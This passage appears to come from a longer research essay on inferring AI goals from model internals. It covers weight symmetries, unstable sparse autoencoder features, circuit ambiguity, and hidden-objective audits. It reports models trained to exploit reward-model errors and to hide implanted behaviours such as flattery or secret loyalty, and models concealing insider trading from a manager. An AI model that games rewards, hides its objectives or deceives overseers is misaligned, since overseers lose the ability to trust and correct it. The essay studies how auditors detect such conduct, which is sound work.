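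Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes the fit between a system and a chosen model. MacDermott and colleagues similarly describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides. But once two evaluators agree on the class of goals, the behavioural model and the environment, they should get the same score for the same policy, so the result isn't a matter of taste. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect or define their goals. Simulations can supply the varied conditions that narrow a family of goals, but anyone who infers a goal from the resulting behaviour still has to say which goals they considered.

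## Judging goals read from a model's internals

Both discrete and continuous ambiguity return when we interpret a model's internals to find its goal. Anyone who has the weights can read them exactly, rerun any computation and change any part of it, none of which a log of behaviour allows. But a person can know every number in a network without knowing what the numbers mean, so access to the weights may not settle what Ana and Ben could not settle from their log.

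### Symmetries of the weights

A neural network computes its output through layers of *hidden units*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes the answer on. One common rule, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 100 units therefore has about $10^{158}$ equivalent orderings. Despite the large number, this is a naming ambiguity, because the orderings differ only in how the units are labelled.

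Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that ReLU networks also have a continuous symmetry. As in a linear network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. So if a unit that tracks the user's approval is twice as active in model X as in model Y, we can't conclude that X cares more about approval. Doing so would be the same mistake as comparing two systems' reward weights without knowing their temperatures.

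Layers without a rule like ReLU allow a general change of basis. Suppose one hidden unit, $h_1$, is 1 if a draft is correct, another, $h_2$, is 1 if the customer will like it, and the next layer adds them to score the draft. We can replace them with $u_1=h_1+h_2$ and $u_2=h_1-h_2$, and make the next layer use only $u_1$. Every draft still gets the same score. But a researcher who examined the units one by one would report two motives in the original network and only one, "correct and popular", in the new network.

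### Sparse autoencoders

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for meaningful *directions* instead, which are combinations of many units. Their main tool is the *sparse autoencoder*. It takes the activations $h$ at some point in the model and tries to rebuild them from a small number of features:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

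Here $z$ lists how strongly each feature is present, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. There are many more features than units, but the rule $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. The popular TopK version keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Training adjusts the weights to bring the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts on which it is active.

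The order of the features is arbitrary for the same reason as the order of hidden units. If the coefficients in $z$ can be negative, the sign of each feature is also arbitrary, because a coefficient of 2 on an "honest" direction and −2 on the opposite, "dishonest" direction reconstruct the same activations. Most versions allow only non-negative coefficients, which fixes the sign. Training usually also gives every direction a length of 1, which removes the continuous freedom to rescale.

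If these features varied only in order and sign, they would be as well identified as the sources in independent component analysis. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights. They matched the features of two runs one to one, so differences in order couldn't affect the result. They did this once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees between the two directions.

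Even by that lenient standard, autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features between runs. Smaller autoencoders on Pythia 160M shared 42%. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. An auditor who finds a convincing "goal feature" therefore can't assume that a second run would contain it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima in the training problem. They recommend treating a set of features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

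### When the subspace recurs but the feature does not

In a later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable features at first, but it levelled off at around 8% after ten billion tokens.

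The individual unstable features differed from run to run, but the *subspace* they spanned recurred. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, containing every combination of the directions that span it. The main directions of the unstable subspace in one run accounted for the unstable features of other runs about as well as those runs' own main directions did.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has coordinates $(3,1)$, with correctness on the first axis and approval on the second. Run 1 finds the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and run 2 finds $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.8,-0.6)$.

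| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coefficients of the two features** | 3 and 1 | 2.6 and 1.8 |
| **Reconstruction** | $(3,1)$ | $(3,1)$ |
| **After deleting the first feature** | $(0,1)$ | $(1.44,-1.08)$ |
| **After deleting both features** | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |

A claim about one feature, such as "deleting this feature removes the model's interest in being correct", depends on the run, while a claim about the plane, such as "deleting this plane changes which draft the model sends", is the same for both runs. The claim about the plane can therefore be identifiable even when the claim about the feature isn't, just as Ana and Ben can report $a+b$ but neither weight on its own.

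Sparsity is supposed to determine the choice of axes. If correctness often occurs without approval, run 1 needs one feature for those cases and run 2 needs two, so run 1 is sparser. Sparsity helps less when many features share a few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly on every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

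However, the recurring subspace in GPT-2 is very large. Measured by effective rank, it takes up 59–65% of the available dimensions, or more than 450 of 768. Finding a goal within it would tell an auditor very little, because a claim about a subspace is useful only if the subspace is small enough for the claim to exclude something. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their artificial data show one way instability can arise, but don't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

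Deleting the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, which mostly responded to things like word fragments and punctuation. This is reassuring for a general description of the model, but less so for an audit, because unstable features also activate less often, and a hidden objective might depend on something that seldom occurs.

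Repeating the training is at least an easy check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but very few features were stable across training runs.

### Attempts at repair

Some newer autoencoders aim to give the same features every time they are trained. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) does this by fixing the order of the features. During training, the method repeatedly discards all the features after some point in the list and trains the remaining ones to rebuild the activations alone, which pushes the most useful features to the front. It builds on an earlier result that, for linear autoencoders, ordinary training identifies only a subspace, while this procedure also identifies the axes within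 it.

For sparse features, the best solution is provably the true set in the true order, provided that every small group of features is linearly independent, no coefficient is negative, and the features can be ranked by how often they occur. If two features are equally common, their order is undetermined, which is the problem we met when naming goals by their frequency. In artificial data with a clear ranking, the average similarity to the true features rose from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma-2 2B, the order became more consistent. Features near the front of the list were more stable than with a rival method, but the features as a whole were less stable.

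Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an autoencoder identifiable if, with unlimited data, independent runs give nearly the same directions and nearly the same coefficients, up to order and sign. They prove that stable directions don't guarantee stable coefficients. For example, if three features in a plane have directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$, the activation $(2,1)$ equals twice the first plus the second, but also the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both versions use two features, so two researchers who agree on all three directions could still disagree about which features are present.

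Nelson and colleagues' remedy allows negative coefficients, discourages features that overlap and occur together, and uses a more powerful encoder. On artificial data, the overlap between the features that two runs marked as active rose from 11% to 99.7%. On Pythia 160M, allowing negative coefficients raised the overlap from 40% to 63%, but the full method lowered it to 38%, despite giving the most accurate reconstructions. They attribute this result to the difficulty of the optimisation. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove feature recovery for another training method. That method also gave more consistent features than TopK on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

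All these guarantees assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and they need further conditions on which features occur together or how often. These assumptions rule out alternative answers, as does assuming that a reward depends only on the state. They may be right, but stability alone doesn't confirm them. If every laboratory used the same random seed, their autoencoders would agree perfectly, but that agreement would not be evidence about the model. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat stability as a minimum requirement for finding the true features.

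### Many circuits for one computation

Researchers who know what a model represents must still find out how it uses that information. They try to do this by finding a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself, and then working out which algorithm it carries out.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this procedure gives a unique answer, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

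They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible part of the network alone and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed every way of reading its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the units' activity. This gave an average of 536 readings per circuit and 45,543 in total. These counts exclude readings that only swap the names 0 and 1.

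Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. To test such an algorithm, a researcher replaces some of the network's activations with those from a different input and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm. They tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places in the network.

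As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because less of the network was idle. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

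These explanations are separate alternatives rather than a continuous family, and they differ in content. The totals overstate the disagreement, though, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places in the network as two incompatible explanations. Location doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses. Ignoring location would still leave some ambiguity, because two different algorithms also passed.

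One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation only has to be good enough for its purpose. If it lets us predict and control the network, it doesn't matter that another explanation does so equally well. This works for prediction in the XOR network, because there are only four inputs and every explanation gives the right output for all of them. With a language model, nobody can check every input. Two circuits that give the same outputs on all the test prompts might give different outputs on others, just as "get the coin" and "reach the far end" predicted different behaviour once the coin moved.

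Another reply is to ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, rather than which algorithm a network uses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. They then check whether a network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score of 0 means they always do, and a score of 1 means the comparison can't tell the networks apart.

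The first test used networks built to detect whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once. Four of the designs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. Different sorting designs scored 0.43 against each other on average, but 0.01 against the duplicate-finding designs. On a sentence-completion task, Pythia models scored 0.73 against each other on average and GPT-2 models 0.92, compared with 0.13 across the two families. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

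The method sorts networks into classes but doesn't show what any class computes. If researchers had established how one small model pursues its goal, they could use the method to extend that finding to a larger model. It can't help if they understand neither model. For language models, they also need to know the circuit before they can make the variants.

### Audits for hidden objectives

In an audit experiment, researchers implant an objective or behaviour in a model, and other people or AI agents try to discover it. Because the researchers know what they implanted, these experiments can show whether examining the model's internals helps to discover it.

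In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that score answers when AI systems are trained, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. An error might be giving answers a higher score for some irrelevant feature. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this training, and three of them uncovered the objective. Their methods included using sparse autoencoders to examine the model's internals, but also trying to provoke revealing behaviour and searching the training data, so their success didn't depend on internals alone.

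The model might have had one general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, or a long list of separate habits. Both explain equally well why it exploited the errors it had practised exploiting. But it also exploited errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which a list of rewarded habits doesn't predict. That behaviour is better evidence for the general objective than any internal feature with a suggestive name.

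The model had read about the unrewarded errors, which leaves another explanation open. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that documents describing a behaviour can be enough to instil it, so some of the generalisation could come from habits the model learned by reading. To test this, one could tell the model that developers have corrected a particular error. A model that wants high scores should then stop exploiting that error if it believes this, while a model acting from habit may carry on.

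AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess, then gave an AI agent different tools for investigating them. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and it succeeded if any guess matched the implanted behaviour.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
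|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Conversation plus prefilled replies, with a helper model writing them | 51.6% |
| Conversation plus raw text completion, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |

Honesty steering adds a direction to the model's activations that is meant to make it more honest. Tools that use the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. They made little difference for models trained on example conversations, and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit in any setting.

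These scores measure how often an agent finds the right description among ten, not whether the evidence rules out the other nine. They also don't distinguish a habit of flattering people from an aim to be liked, since either description could match "flattery".

Two models that show an implanted behaviour equally often can give an auditor different internal evidence, depending on how they were trained. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares models trained in different ways to show the same behaviour. In one pair, both models showed it 71% of the time, but one had become so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they would produce, revealed words related to the behaviour more often in the undamaged model. Across 19 models, the lens worked better on those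 that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

Success with implanted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use and tested its causes by editing the prompt. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

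Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, didn't improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. Descriptions of the activations usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, the causal connection appeared in only 0.6% of one tool's descriptions. They suggest that narrow training leaves a conspicuous trace, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas a natural cause is one feature of the prompt among many. They didn't let the agent change anything inside the model, because that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

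### Whose objective is it?

Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that even if an audit finds that a model misleads people in order to achieve something, the finding doesn't show whose objective that is. The objective could come from the prompt, from a character the model is playing, or from patterns in its training data.

Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured how probable each answer was before the software picked one. In some experiments, Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. Every run had the same text up to "DONE", and so the same internal state, which means that none of those answers could report a choice specific to that run. For the same reason, a model's later account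 of its goal is weak evidence that it had that goal earlier.

Other experiments used a simulated trader that had acted on inside information and had to report to a manager. Both models favoured concealment more when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The effect was much smaller under some wordings of the question, but it suggests that being able to mislead someone affected the models' answers.

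The source of the objective was harder to establish. Telling the trader to maximise returns increased concealment in Gemma by 12 points when concealment protected the profits, but also by 3 points when concealment forfeited the profits. An agent that was only pursuing the stated objective should have concealed less in the second case. Shkolnikov calls this comparison exploratory because checks on whether the models had understood the payoffs fell short. In another experiment, the models received an objective and a reason to hide the tip. Explicitly telling them to hide it increased concealment by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so the objective alone hadn't led them to the same strategy.

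Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows a deceptive objective belonging to a model itself. This is a fair warning about experiments that supply a role, a motive and an opportunity, but it may be impossible to meet as a standard for ownership. Everything a trained model does comes from its training and its input, so an objective that came from neither could hardly exist. People also get their aims from their genes and upbringing, and we still call those aims theirs.

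An objective learned by imitation can do as much harm as any other, so the more useful question for someone deciding whether to deploy a model is whether the objective goes away when the prompt changes. If a model acting as a trader stops concealing information once nobody mentions profits, the prompt is a necessary part of the explanation. If a model conceals information in many unrelated roles, including ones that reward openness, the cause is more likely to be in the weights, and the developer has to deal with it there.

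### What changing the internals adds

Reading activations, as with the probes in the grid-world study, can show that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Changing the activations can show that they affect behaviour, but an unusual change may cause effects that never occur in normal operation. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute over whether some interventions activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network normally works.

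Suppose the two-state system's activations distinguish state A from state B, and we train a probe to read off the value the system assigns to each. We could train the probe to give 1.76 for A and 2.46 for B, as under Reward 1, or 1.76 and 0.46, as under Reward 2. Either probe would work perfectly, because a probe that can tell two states apart can attach any two numbers to them. So the probe's values come from the reward we assumed when we trained it.

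Suppose we find the part of the network that represents whether the door out of A is open and set it to "blocked" without touching the door.

| How often the system then tries to leave A | Most direct interpretation |
|---|---|
| 50% | It plans, and its reward is like Reward 1 |
| 73% | It plans, and its reward is like Reward 2 |
| 59%, as before | Its choices don't depend on this representation |

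This could replace blocking the real door when doing so would be expensive or dangerous, or when the model might recognise it as a test. The last row could mean that we changed the wrong part, or that the system doesn't plan at all and only stores how likely each action is. In the second case, there is no stored reward to find, so looking inside the network can't tell us whether the system has Reward 1 or Reward 2.

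The experiment doesn't determine the sign of the reward. If the unit holding the reward is linear, reversing the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights turns a maximiser of $R$ into a minimiser of $-R$ without changing any of its choices, which is another symmetry of the network. So calling the stored number a reward or a penalty requires the same assumption about rationality as before.

Finding a representation that affects a model's behaviour doesn't show whether the model treats the thing represented as an end or a means. Suppose that deleting a small "approval" subspace makes a model stop agreeing with users' false claims. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of approval when it decides whether to agree. But it might seek approval for its own sake, or because pleased users end the conversation sooner. To test this, we could leave the subspace intact and change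 what the model expects approval to lead to. If the model still agrees just as often when it expects agreement to prolong the conversation, a wish to finish quickly can't be the main reason.
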